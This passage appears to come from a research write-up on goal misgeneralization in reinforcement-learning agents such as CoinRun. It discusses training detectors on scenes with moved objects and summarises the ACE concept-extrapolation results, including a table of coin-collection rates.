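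Nobody appears to have tested moving objects as a form of corruption for training a detector on a game agent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), the closest work found, instead changes the levels that the agent itself trains on. The cheese in its mazes is normally in one corner, and some of the edits move it to a random position. This suggests that such edits are practical but provides no evidence about detection.

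A strong objection to the proposal is that a designer who thinks of moving the coin can put moved coins in the agent's training levels. Doing so in 2% of levels was enough for a large improvement, and the agent would then need no alarm for this shift. Detection training would make more sense if the designer can create the changed scene but doesn't know what the agent should do in it, because labeling the scene "unfamiliar" doesn't require deciding whether the coin or the wall is the real goal.

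Training the head on some moved objects would be even more useful if it also helped the head detect others that the designer never thought of. CoinRun is a poor place to test this because its enemies and obstacles already appear in many positions. Moving one of them often produces another ordinary level, and labelling that level "unfamiliar" would cause false alarms. The useful objects to move are those whose position hardly varied in training. A program could look for them by recording where each type of object appears, which might also reveal the gap in the training levels before anyone builds a detector.

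A custom maze would allow a cleaner test. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 8 × 8 mazes with objects in three colours and four shapes. Some objects are distractors that don't affect the reward. Researchers could keep several distractors in fixed areas during training, show the detection head examples in which some of them have moved, and then test it on examples in which the others have moved. If the head flagged only the objects it had seen moved, the method would offer little protection against unforeseen changes.

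If the CoinRun agent's features omit the coin, a detached head on them would probably fail, so a test should use a shared head or a separate network. The asking policy with raw frames shows that a network can learn to recognize the misplaced coin, but that policy learned from rewards on the test levels.

### Learning the goal from unlabelled levels

Another approach is to let the agent gather frames from the changed game and work out which goals are possible. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) did this in the paper *CoinRun*, using ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). The agent first trained with the coin on the right. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins, where it received no rewards. It moved mainly right and saved images from the first 50 steps of each level.

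ACE compared the new images with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two possible reward functions, which matched reaching the right end and getting the coin. A "prudent" version of the agent maximized the average of the two. In the full version, a person looked at an example image for each and chose the coin, which gave the agent a single bit of information. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps, using its own estimate of the chosen reward.

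The researchers tested the agents on another 50,000 levels. They also included a policy that switched at random between moving right and two diagonal moves to the right.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.5% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.1% |
| Prudent ACE | 65.4% |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.7% |

The standard agent was only 3.6 percentage points better than the random policy, probably because it had learned to avoid obstacles. ACE was 16.2 points better, and it went back for a coin in a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the wall. It still missed the coin in 28% of levels, so the paper's claim to have solved the challenge is too strong. The algorithm is also proprietary, which makes the result hard for others to check.

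An OOD detector is supposed to work on the first unfamiliar frame, while ACE needs time in the changed game and a person who can judge the two goals. ACE's two reward functions give similar values when the coin is beside the wall and different values when the agent can reach one without the other, so in principle the agent could treat a large difference as an alarm and ask for help. Frames with artificially moved coins might also replace the unlabelled test frames, so that the agent could learn both possible goals before deployment. Armstrong and colleagues did not test either idea.
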